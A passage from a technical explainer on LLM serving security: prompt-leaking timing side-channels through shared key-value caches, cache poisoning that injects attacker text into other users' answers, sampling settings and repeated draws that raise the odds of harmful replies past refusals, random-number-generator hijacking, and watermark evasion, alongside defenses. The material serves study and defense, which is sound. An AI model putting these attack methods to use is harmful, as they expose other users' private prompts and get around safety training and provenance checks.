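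The most direct protection against a co-tenant is to stop other customers from running their own programs on the GPU that serves the model, but the provider then loses the savings from sharing that GPU.

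## The key-value cache

A model's weights are the same for every customer, but the server also stores data that depends on what each customer writes. It keeps the key and value of every token it has processed, because later tokens attend to them. It can discard each token's query after processing that token, because later tokens don't use it.

The cache contains one key and one value per token for every key-value head in every layer, so its size in bytes is

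$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

Llama-3-70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token, or about 33 GB for a context of 100,000 tokens. It would be eight times as large if each query head had its own key-value head instead of sharing one with seven others.

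In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) ran this model on two GPUs with 94 GB of memory each. The weights took up 131.5 GB, leaving 56.6 GB for the cache, which isn't enough for two contexts of 100,000 tokens.

### Why servers share prefixes

Besides compressing the cache, servers can save space by storing the entries for identical text only once. Suppose the email assistant's instructions and tool descriptions come to 5,000 tokens, and 20 managers are using it at the same time. Twenty copies of those entries would take up 33 GB, compared with 1.6 GB for one shared copy.

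Sharing also saves computation, because the server can skip prompt processing for text already in the cache. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which this shortened the wait for the first token by up to 73%. Providers pass on some of the savings. OpenAI charged 90% less for cached input tokens on its GPT-5 models (Fahey, *CacheProbe*, 2026).

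Two requests can normally share cache entries only for their shared prefix, the identical tokens at the start of both. The model computes a token's key and value from its vector, which after the first layer contains information from the tokens before it. If two requests are identical up to position $t$, their keys and values are too. After the first difference, even the same word has different entries, so "Friday" in one email can't use the entry for "Friday" in another if the text before it differs.

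vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source servers, look for cached prefixes differently. vLLM divides text into blocks, often of 16 tokens, and looks up each block by a hash of that block and everything before it. SGLang keeps cached text in a tree and follows the branches token by token. Both normally keep entries until memory runs out, then remove the least recently used ones.

### How a fast reply reveals a prompt

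Suppose a co-tenant has his own account with the email assistant and wants to know whether anyone has received an email about moving a Thursday delivery. When the manager asks for her summary, the server stores entries for the developer's instructions, her request and the stranger's email, in that order. The co-tenant then sends a request that begins the same way and continues with his guess at the email. If he guesses right, the server reuses more of the stored entries and returns the first token sooner. If that token arrives clearly faster than it does for random text of the same length, someone has probably sent the guessed text recently.

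The attacker doesn't learn who sent the prompt, and he also has to reproduce all the text before the secret correctly. Having an account with the same assistant helps, because the developer's code adds the assistant's instructions to his prompts.

Pennas and colleagues measured when the time difference is large enough to notice. The difference grew with the length of the shared prefix and the size of the model, because the server skips more work when either is larger. It shrank on faster GPUs and nearly disappeared on a busy server, where most of the delay came from requests waiting in line. They found almost no difference with a model with half a billion weights.

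### The 2024 audit

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this leak. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. For one set of timings, a "victim" account first sent a prompt, and an "attacker" account then sent another with the same first 95%. For the other set, they timed fresh random prompts. Each set had 250 timings. If $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ are the shares of replies that arrived within time $t$ in the two sets, the test looks for the largest gap between them:

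$$D = \max_t \big(F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\big)$$

For example, if 70% of the first set but only 20% of the second arrived within 0.4 seconds, the gap at that point would be 0.5. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if a gap as large as the one they found would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

They found caching at 8 of the 17 providers, 7 of which shared the cache between unrelated customers. At two of the seven, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organization, as the companies' documentation stated.

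A negative result doesn't prove that a provider wasn't caching. DeepSeek's API reported cached tokens, but the researchers couldn't detect any difference in its response times. The positive results are out of date, since at least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

The leak can also reveal a model's architecture. Texts with different endings can share a cached prefix only if tokens don't attend to later ones. Gu and colleagues detected this sharing in OpenAI's embedding model, so they concluded that it was a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

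### The same leak through a gateway

Pennas and colleagues report that major providers now separate caches by organization, workspace, subscription, account or project. This only helps if each customer has their own account with the provider. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, normally uses its own account for all its customers.

In November and December 2025, Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. He found no cache sharing between two accounts that contacted the provider directly, but he found sharing at all three providers when requests went through OpenRouter with its default setting. Response times revealed the sharing at Fireworks. They didn't at Groq, but an attacker there can detect it without timing anything, because the API reports how many input tokens came from the cache. Whenever the API gave a count, it showed that the attacker's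 request had reused the victim's prefix.

The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Only 4.8% of the requests showed a match, far below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for detecting sharing this way. But prompts of random letters shouldn't match at all, so even a few matches suggest that the separation was incomplete.

The sharing disappeared when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys. A developer who can't do that could start each customer's prompt with a different secret random string. Since matches begin at the first token, this would prevent sharing between customers while letting each one reuse their own text. Fahey would prefer that gateways pass on an identifier for each user and that providers use it to separate caches. OpenRouter acknowledged his report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond after he sent an invitation.

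### Reconstructing a prompt

Confirming a guess is much easier than discovering unknown text. In principle, an attacker can discover text by guessing the next token, checking whether it is in the cache, adding it to his prefix if it is, and repeating. Gu and colleagues reported that they couldn't do this because they couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token. This contradicts Fahey's claim that the 2024 audit showed the attack to be feasible at major providers. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt puts his own guess in the cache.

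*I Know What You Asked*, presented by Wu, Zhang and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, describes an attack that does not require measuring response times. When requests are waiting, SGLang can serve those with the longest cached prefix first, so an attacker who submits several guesses together can recognize the right one by the order of the replies. The attacker generates the guesses with a language model on their own computer.

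Wu and colleagues report success rates of 95% for recovering whole prompts, 98% for templates when the attacker knows the user's input, and 99% for the user's input when the attacker knows the template. These figures include partial recoveries. With no prior knowledge, the researchers recovered 56 of 180 prompts from an online marketplace completely and 102 partly. They recovered 899 of 1,000 simple instructions completely.

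The attacker needs fewer guesses when the text is more predictable. In a prompt about European history, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background information and 24 with it. When the attacker knew the template of a fitness prompt, it took 60 requests to find the user's sex, age, weight and height. These counts leave out the filler requests that let the attacker tell the order of replies.

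The test conditions favored the attacker. Wu and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on their own SGLang server with one GPU, and the attacker used the same model to generate guesses. In the cost tests, only one other user was sending prompts. In a separate test, the attack recovered less text once more than 200 simulated users competed for memory. The researchers didn't try it on a public cloud, where the attacker's request may go to a different machine from the victim's. Private text can therefore leak from a shared SGLang server, but these results don't show how often the attack would work against a large provider.

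### Separating customers

A server can give each customer a separate cache, so that one customer's requests can't match another's. vLLM doesn't do this by default, but the operator can do it with a cache salt, an extra value that goes into the hash of each block. Two requests can match only if they have the same salt. If a whole company shares one salt, colleagues can still probe each other's prompts.

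Researchers disagree about how much separate caches slow inference. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep much of the benefit of caching, because different customers rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Chu and colleagues found that separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2% to 9% with Llama-2-13B and by 8% to 39% with Llama-2-70B. The rate of reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63% in the three collections of prompts they examined, so the slowdown depends on the service. If every request starts with the same long instructions, most of the slowdown probably comes from recomputing them for each user, and an operator could share the cache entries for those instructions while separating everything after them.

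### Sharing selectively

Chu and colleagues' SafeKV treats every new entry as private until it has checked the text for personal information. Simple rules catch things like phone numbers, a small language model checks what the rules can't decide, and a larger one handles the cases still in doubt. Pennas and colleagues found that their reimplementation of SafeKV protected about 97% of prompts containing personal information but missed some indirect statements, such as "I pick up insulin weekly".

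CacheSolidarity records which customer created each entry and ignores the content. Suppose the manager's prompt contains the developer's instructions followed by a form with her company's name. When a second customer's request reuses the instructions and the start of the form, the server flags the last block they share. A third customer can still reuse everything up to that block, but not the manager's private text after it, even if he guesses the company's name correctly.

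This defense fails if the attacker is the first to reuse the prefix and his first guess is right, or if the secret is in the very first block. In the researchers' tests, about 4% of prompts with personal information remained unprotected. Compared with separate caches, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70% more of the cache and shortened the wait for the first token by up to 30%. It can switch itself off when the server is too busy for timings to reveal anything. Switching off is reasonable against timing attacks, but it may leave the server exposed to an attack like Wu and colleagues', which uses the order of replies and relies on requests having to wait.

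### Hiding the speed

Gu and colleagues suggest that providers could delay cached replies until they look uncached. Customers would then lose the faster reply, but the provider would still save computation. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, apply this delay only when someone seems to be guessing. For each user, the server counts how many different continuations they have tried after a sensitive prefix. By default, the first one gets a normal reply. If the user quickly tries another, the server starts holding back replies by

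$$\Delta = \max(0, \tau - t)$$

where $t$ is the time the first token was ready and $\tau$ is a typical slow time for an uncached reply. It delays every token by the same amount, so the rhythm of the reply doesn't change. In a test with Llama-3-8B, an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418. Mirage also shuffles the order of suspicious replies that arrive together.

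Counting attempts works because an attacker must make many guesses. If a secret has $H$ bits of uncertainty and each reply reveals at most $C$ bits, the attacker needs at least about $H/C$ attempts. A name chosen at random from 500 has about 9 bits, so even perfect yes-or-no questions would take nine attempts. Testing one name at a time takes about 250 attempts on average, and a single guess has a 1 in 500 chance of being right.

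Yan and Zhang compared four defenses on their own SGLang server, using three models and three published attacks. The table shows the range of attack success and how much longer users waited for the first token when they sent public, harmless prompts.

| Defense | Attack success | Added wait on public prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% to 92.4% | none |
| Separate caches | 0% to 1.0% | 44% to 46% on the largest model |
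| Cache salts | 0% | 44% to 46% on the largest model |
| SafeKV | 0% to 2.0% | almost none |
| Mirage | 0% to 0.4% | at most 1.5% |

Public prompts are the best case for SafeKV and Mirage, since neither needs to intervene. Pennas and colleagues found SafeKV noticeably slower when its checking model shared a GPU with the main model. All the favorable figures for CacheSolidarity and Mirage come from their own inventors. Mirage keeps a separate count for each registered user, so someone with fifty accounts could apparently make fifty guesses without delay.

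Separate caches are safer for medical or legal text. Pennas and colleagues recommend them over their own system when a service needs complete protection.

### Entries that belong to other text

A cache can also change the model's output if the server uses entries computed for different text. Exact prefix matching is meant to prevent this, though reusing cached entries may still cause tiny numerical differences. Gu and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's embedding model returned slightly different vectors when a prompt came from the cache, perhaps because the cache stored numbers at lower precision.

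A server that finds blocks by their hash can pick the wrong one if two different blocks have the same hash, which is called a collision. With $n$ blocks and a hash of $b$ bits, the probability of any accidental collision is roughly

$$\frac{n^2}{2^{b+1}}$$

With 10 million cached blocks and 64-bit hashes, the chance that any two blocks collide by accident is less than 1 in 300,000. But if the hash function is weak and contains no secret, an attacker could cause a collision deliberately. Knowing a common prompt, he could search for other text with the same hash and send it first, so that the server uses his cache entries for the next customer's prompt. He needs only ordinary access to a server that shares its cache between customers. Cryptographic hashes make the search impractical, and secret salts prevent him from computing another customer's hashes. A server can also compare the actual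 tokens before it uses a block, as SGLang's tree does.

### Reuse outside the original position

Prefix matching wastes computation when many requests contain the same passage in different places. Some newer systems therefore use position-independent reuse, storing a passage's entries and reusing them wherever the passage appears, even after different text. The stored entries still contain information from the text that originally came before the passage, so the systems recompute some of them, typically 10% to 20%, to keep answers accurate.

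*HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. Suppose many people at the manager's company ask questions about the same delivery policy. An attacker sends a request that contains the policy, preceded by text designed to influence the model. The policy's entries now depend partly on that text. If the manager later includes the policy in her request, the server may reuse those entries, and the attacker's text then influences her answer even though it isn't in her context.

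The researchers report an average success rate of 94% with a single attempt. The attack still worked when the server recomputed half the entries, and when only 10% of the matching passages came from the cache. Its influence lasted through more than 1,000 tokens of unrelated text. An input filter on the manager's request would find only the genuine policy.

This attack needs an ordinary user's access, a server that combines position-independent reuse with sharing between customers, and a passage that others are likely to send. Zhang and colleagues' attacker prepares his text on a copy of the model or a similar one, then sends it in his own requests. A content author might manage something similar by putting his text before a copy of the policy in an email, if the assistant then stores the policy's entries. Separate caches for each customer would stop the attacker from reaching other customers.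 An operator could still share common passages by computing their entries itself, with no customer's text before them.

The same effect can occur within one conversation. Suppose a model reasons about the stranger's email and then answers. The server deletes the reasoning but keeps the answer's cache entries, which still contain information from the reasoning, including anything the stranger planted there through the email. Exact prefix matching avoids this because the shortened conversation stops matching the cached one at the point of deletion, so the server has to recompute the answer's entries. The stranger would need no extra access, but the server would have to reuse the old entries instead of recomputing them.

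### Tampering with the cache

An attacker who has broken into the host can change the cache directly. Zhang and colleagues describe HistorySwap, an earlier attack that replaces part of an active conversation's cache with entries from a conversation on another topic. The logged prompt stays the same, so a developer who reads it later wouldn't see why the model changed the subject. The same attacker could also alter the prompt or the reply, but a change to the cache is harder to trace.

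CacheTrap, another earlier attack, flips bits in stored values to make a model give a particular wrong classification. Zhang and colleagues classify it as needing system-level access, but as with bit flips in weights, an attacker might only need to run his own programs on the same GPU, if its memory is vulnerable. A flipped bit in a private block affects one conversation, while one in a shared block can affect every customer whose request begins with the same text. The damage lasts until the server removes the block, so emptying the cache repairs it, though replies are slower while the cache refills.

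### Caches of whole answers

A semantic cache stores finished replies instead of keys and values. It turns each new question into a vector and compares it with the vectors of earlier questions. If two vectors are similar enough, the service returns the old reply without running the model.

Reusing stored replies makes the difference in speed much larger. In Yan and Zhang's tests, a stored reply arrived 70 to 450 milliseconds sooner than a new one. An attacker who knew that someone had asked about one of ten medical topics identified the topic in 96% to 99% of trials. With 40 possible topics, the success rate fell to between 54% and 62%. The attacker can use a similar question without knowing the exact wording. A version of Mirage that counts how many topics someone asks about reduced both rates to about chance.

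Semantic caches can also give wrong answers without any attack. A loose threshold could treat "Can we move Thursday's delivery?" and "Can we move Tuesday's delivery?" as the same question. If customers share the cache, a user could also word a common question to produce a misleading reply, which the service might then give to others. Separate caches limit such replies to the user's own account, and a stricter threshold reduces mix-ups, but both make the service run the model more often.

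## Sampling the next token

Each round of decoding produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 in total, and the server uses them to pick the next token. The earlier steps are meant to be deterministic, but here the software usually adds randomness deliberately, so a user who dislikes one answer can ask for a different one.

### From logits to one token

The simplest rule, greedy choice, takes the token with the highest logit every time. Most services draw at random instead, using probabilities that depend on a setting called temperature:

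$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A lower temperature favors the most likely tokens more strongly, and a higher one evens out the probabilities. Since $T = 0$ would divide by zero, servers treat it as a request for greedy choice. Even then, rounding on a busy server can change an answer.

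Suppose a user sends a forbidden request and only two first tokens are possible, a refusal with a logit of 5 and a compliant opening with a logit of 1. The compliant opening then has a probability of $1/(1+e^{4/T})$:

| Temperature | Refusal | Compliant opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |

Raising the temperature affects every token of the reply, so a reply that begins by complying with the attacker's request may soon turn into nonsense. Suppose the right token has a logit of 20 and 100,000 other tokens each have a logit of 0. The server picks the right token 99.98% of the time at $T = 1$, but only 18% of the time at $T = 2$.

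Servers can cut off this long tail of unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, adds tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches $p$. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. The server then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

In the earlier example of a summary that could begin with "The" (70%), "A" (26%) or "Delivery" (3.5%), a top-k of 2, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.1 would all remove "Delivery". Their effects differ more when many tokens are equally likely. If 50 tokens have a probability of 2% each, top-k keeps 2 of them, top-p keeps 48 and min-p keeps all 50.

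*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces top-k to a 2018 paper by Fan and colleagues and top-p to a 2020 paper by Holtzman and colleagues, who had found that greedy choice often produces repetitive text. Both methods are meant to improve the text, but they also affect refusals. At $T = 1$, a top-p of 0.95 removes the compliant opening from the two-token example, because the refusal's 98.2% probability already exceeds 95%. AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference page for Claude models on Amazon's cloud, gives a looser default of 0.999, which keeps the compliant opening at $T = 1$.

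The order of these steps also matters, because the same temperature and top-p can allow a token on one server and exclude it on another. vLLM applies the temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p, before drawing a token. At $T = 2$ the refusal has only 88.1% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.95 keeps the compliant opening. llama.cpp applies temperature last by default, so top-p uses the original probabilities and removes the compliant opening, and no temperature can restore it.

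### Repeated draws

The earlier formula for repeated attempts, $1 - (1-p)^k$, also applies to random draws. At $T = 1$, where $p = 1.8\%$, a user who makes 100 attempts has about an 84% chance of getting the compliant opening at least once. At $T = 0.5$, the chance over 100 attempts is 3%. For an even chance of getting it at least once, the user needs 2,067 attempts at $T = 0.5$, 39 at $T = 1$ and 6 at $T = 2$.

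Repeated identical requests are nearly independent, as the formula assumes, because the model computes the same probabilities each time and the server draws new random numbers. The user needs no special access to repeat a request. The formula still overstates the chance of a fully harmful reply, because most replies that start compliantly don't become fully harmful, as Li and colleagues found with respelled requests.

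The formula also requires the success probability for one particular request, so using an average over many requests can mislead. Suppose half of a set of requests succeed 3.6% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average is 1.8%, but a hundred attempts at each request would produce at least one success for only about 49% of the requests.

A content author normally gets one sample per email and can't influence the temperature. But if the stranger's injection works 1.8% of the time and he sends it to a hundred managers with the same assistant, he too has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once, though he can't choose with which manager.

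### What one greedy answer misses

In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that changing the sampling settings alone could undo much of the safety training of that year's open-weight chat models. They tried dozens of values for temperature, top-k and top-p on 11 models and kept the most harmful answer to each request. On some models, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 0% to more than 95%. Part of the increase came from removing the standard system prompt. Trying dozens of settings also means drawing dozens of answers, so the method doesn't separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repeated sampling.

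Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) isolated the second effect in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times by sampling at $T = 1$. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

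| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The share rose by a factor of 6 to 60, depending on the model. The factor of 60, for Olmo, is imprecise because it compares a single request with 56. The ranking also changed. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied in the greedy test, but with repeated sampling, the share of requests that got harmful answers was 10 percentage points higher for Llama.

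Mistakes by the judge could explain part of the rise. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests at least once in 10,000 answers each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's low total suggests that this judge made mistakes far less often, at least on Olmo's refusals. None of the five models was a large commercial one, and few attackers would send one request 10,000 times.

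Still, the result shows why a single greedy answer is a poor safety test. It tells the tester which reply the model reaches by taking the top token at every step, and almost nothing about how likely the other replies are. Repeated sampling gives a limit. If $k$ sampled answers contain no harmful one, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability is below roughly

$$\frac{3}{k}$$

A hundred clean answers are therefore still consistent with a harmful answer 3% of the time, and 10,000 clean answers with one 0.03% of the time. A popular service can't ignore even very small probabilities. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million requests a day. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will produce an average of one harmful answer a day.

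Since 10,000 answers per request are expensive, the researchers also developed a shortcut based on importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's residual stream that makes harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ under the original model, $q(x)$ its probability under the unsafe version, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

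$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. In the researchers' tests, this method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires the model's weights, so a provider can use it but a developer who rents the model can't.

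Even an accurate estimate of the probability of a harmful answer holds only for the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites of a request, not written as jailbreaks, could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. A user who rewords a request between attempts may therefore be more likely to get a harmful answer than one who resends the same text.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that greedy tests underestimate rare dangerous answers. They object to a proposal by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, to treat varying answers to identical requests as a bug and fix it. The two positions conflict less than their phrase "deterministic inference kills" suggests. A tester can remove rounding differences, sample at $T = 1$ and record the random numbers, which gives both a varied sample and a repeatable test. Joshi and colleagues make the good point that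 in a deployed system with greedy choice, an attack that works once keeps working. The stranger could therefore test his email on his own account and expect almost the same result on the manager's.

### Seeds and random numbers

To draw a token, the server can lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. In the two-token example at $T = 1$, the refusal covers 0 to 0.982 and the compliant opening covers the rest. The server then takes a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains it.

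The number normally comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that computes each number from an internal state. A toy generator could use the rule

$$x_{n+1} = (5x_n + 3) \bmod 16$$

and divide each result by 16. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11, which become 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875. The starting value is the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, and anyone who knows the rule and the current state can calculate every later number.

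Some interfaces let the caller choose the seed, mainly for testing. Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical answers. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes it as a best effort, and Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" results. A caller who tries a hundred seeds gains no more than one who samples a hundred times without choosing a seed, except that he can reuse a seed that produced the reply he wanted. A developer could fix the seed so that repeating a request usually returns the same reply, but a user could still reword the request to get a different one.

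Mersenne Twister, a common generator, is predictable in the same way as the toy one. Someone who sees 624 of its outputs in a row can reconstruct its whole state. But a user sees only the chosen tokens, and can tell from each token only which interval the number fell into. If the token had a probability of 98%, the user learns almost nothing about the number.

### Hijacking the generator

*Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang et al., 2026) studies an attacker who replaces the random number generator. The attacker's code runs inside the inference process, for example because he hid it in a software package that the server installs. The code reads the final probabilities, finds the interval of the token he wants, and returns a number from that interval. To force the compliant opening in the example, it could return 0.99.

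The researchers ran 540 trials of this attack on GPT-2, using three temperatures and three values of top-p. They counted a trial as successful only if every token matched the attacker's text, which happened in 538 of them. In the other two, a target token had a probability below one in 10 million, and its interval was too narrow for the number format to represent. On four newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the attack succeeded in all 720 trials. Safety training made no difference, because it changes the probabilities and the attack happens after they are computed.

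Whoever chooses the random number chooses the token, so working code should succeed close to 100% of the time, and we learn little about the models from these rates. It matters more whether the attack has any advantage over simpler methods. The attacker has a host intruder's access to the process, so he could often replace the chosen token or the finished text directly, without calculating any intervals.

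Direct replacement can output tokens that top-p or another truncation method has removed, which a hijacked random number generator can't do. A removed token has no interval, so no random number can select it. With a top-p of 0.95 at $T = 1$, the hijacked generator couldn't produce the compliant opening. The high success rates with top-p switched on must therefore come from targets that survived the truncation.

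The attack leaves the weights, the prompt and the logits unchanged, so checks on those don't detect it. You et al. claim that it also evades perplexity monitoring, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model. That can't hold for every target. If the attacker forces twenty tokens in a row that each had a probability of 1%, the sequence has a probability of 1 in $10^{40}$, and anyone who logs the probabilities of the chosen tokens could notice.

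The paper is also only partly right that Mersenne Twister is the default random number generator in PyTorch and several inference engines. PyTorch uses it on CPUs, but on NVIDIA GPUs, where most large models run, it uses Philox. The difference matters to an attacker who hopes to predict the generator's output, but hardly affects one who replaces that output.

You et al. propose taking random numbers from a hardware device that measures quantum noise. In 100 trials, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. It added 0.6% to the median time per token, but the slowest 5% of tokens took at least 59% longer. The device protects against a compromised generator but not a compromised server. In the test, the software read the numbers from a file of 50 million values stored in advance, and an intruder with access to the process could change those values or the code that reads them.

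The researchers point out that a cryptographic generator wouldn't help either, because the attacker can replace that too. Operators should first verify the signatures and hashes of the packages they install, which is cheaper than buying new hardware and also catches many other kinds of tampering.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A provider can use the random draw to watermark text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark, which does this with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A secret key and the last few words determine the choice, in place of an ordinary random number. The words still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether a long passage matches the choices the key would have produced.

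This only works where the model has a real choice. Anthropic's example is Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the key can't affect the result. Lowering the temperature also reduces the amount of choice. In the two-token example, the keyed number would select the less likely token about once in 8 draws at $T = 2$, but only about once in 3,000 at $T = 0.5$. With greedy choice, the keyed number would have no effect, so a watermark that depends entirely on the draw would disappear.

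Changing the sampling settings can therefore remove a watermark from a model's text if the model still accepts non-default values. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the mark if the request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Only an API caller can change these settings, but anyone can weaken the mark later by rewriting the text. Very short passages and heavily edited or translated ones may also lack a detectable mark.

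Another family of watermarks changes the logits before the draw. The software uses a key and the recent text to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list", then raises the logits of the green tokens. This can have some effect even with greedy choice. If "The" has a logit of 4 and "A" has 3, adding 2 to "A" makes it the winner. A detector with the key counts the green tokens. If $g$ of $n$ tokens are green and ordinary text would have a share $\gamma$, the score is

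$$\frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If 130 of 200 tokens are green and the expected share is one half, the score is about 4.2, which would rarely happen by chance.

*Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the generator attack to such watermarks. The attacker favors certain words, such as a brand name, and tries to preserve the watermark so that the text still looks like the provider's genuine output. The paper reports that none of six detectors detected the change and that the watermark score rose by a factor of up to 2.42. Its main argument is that the attacker's words are independent of the green list, which would explain an unchanged score but not a higher one. The attack again requires control of the server's software, but it is a reason not to treat a watermark as proof that nobody has tampered with a text.

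### Who still controls the settings

Providers of the leading hosted models have taken most of these settings away from callers. Anthropic first told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p but not both. Its Opus models have rejected requests with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k since Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic confirms that this applies to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three for these newer models. In August 2026, Anthropic also removed the settings from its Python library, so passing them now causes an error before the request leaves the developer's machine.

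OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings, and any request for token probabilities, unless they have turned reasoning off.

| Model | Can the caller change temperature or top-p? |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | one of them, not both |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | no |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | no |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | no, because reasoning is always on |
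| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off |
| Open-weight model on one's own machine | yes |

Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI has since introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The GPT-6 guide doesn't cover these models, so the same rule may not apply to them.

Gateways can hide these restrictions. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the gateway ignores the removed settings for Claude Sonnet 5 instead of rejecting them. A developer who sets $T = 0$ gets an ordinary sampled answer and no error message. If she is testing the email assistant's refusals, she may mistake one random sample for its greedy behavior.

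The change mainly affects API callers, since chat users rarely had these settings.

### What rate limits and output checks must handle

Fixed settings stop a caller from raising the temperature, turning off truncation or searching for the combination that weakens refusals most. In the two-token example, they keep the probability of the compliant opening at 1.8% instead of letting the caller raise it to 11.9%. They also block one easy way to remove a watermark. But the provider still samples at its chosen temperature, so a user who makes a hundred attempts has an 84% chance of getting the compliant opening at least once.

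A rate limit that cuts a user's attempts from a hundred to ten lowers the chance of at least one success from 84% to 17%. But ordinary rate limits count all requests, so a developer with many honest customers needs a high limit. A limit on repeated attempts at similar forbidden requests would be more useful, though the provider first has to recognize that they are similar. If the limit applies per account, a user with ten accounts can still make a hundred attempts.

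Resellers make counting harder because many people share one account with the provider. Since October 2026, Anthropic has let platforms and gateways state which end customer sent each request, so that it can restrict one customer without blocking the whole platform. This relies on the platform to identify its customers correctly.

Checks on the output reduce the probability that any one attempt succeeds. If a check misses a share $m$ of harmful replies, the chance of success over $k$ attempts becomes

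$$1 - (1 - mp)^k$$

With $p = 1.8\%$ and a check that misses 5% of the replies it should catch, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 9%. This assumes that the check's mistakes are random. If it consistently misses one style of reply, the user only has to draw one such reply and can then ask for more like it.

An output check can also catch a harmful reply whether it came from chance in sampling, an injection in the stranger's email or a hijacked generator, as long as the check runs outside the compromised process. It requires extra computation on every reply and sometimes blocks a harmless one. If the assistant can send mail, the check has to run before the message is sent, because refusing afterward can't recall it.

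## Forced openings, output grammars and token biases

Three request features let an API caller constrain the reply. With a forced opening, the caller writes the first words and the model continues from there. An output grammar determines which tokens are allowed at each point in the reply. A token bias raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens.

Developers have good reasons to use all three. The email assistant's developer could start every summary with "The sender asks", so that the model skips the pleasantries. If her code enters delivery dates in a calendar, a grammar ensures that every reply has the same fields. A negative bias can keep an unwanted word out of the summaries. The stranger can't set any of these through his email, and the manager can't either unless the assistant lets her.

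### Skipping the point of refusal

A model writes a reply one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

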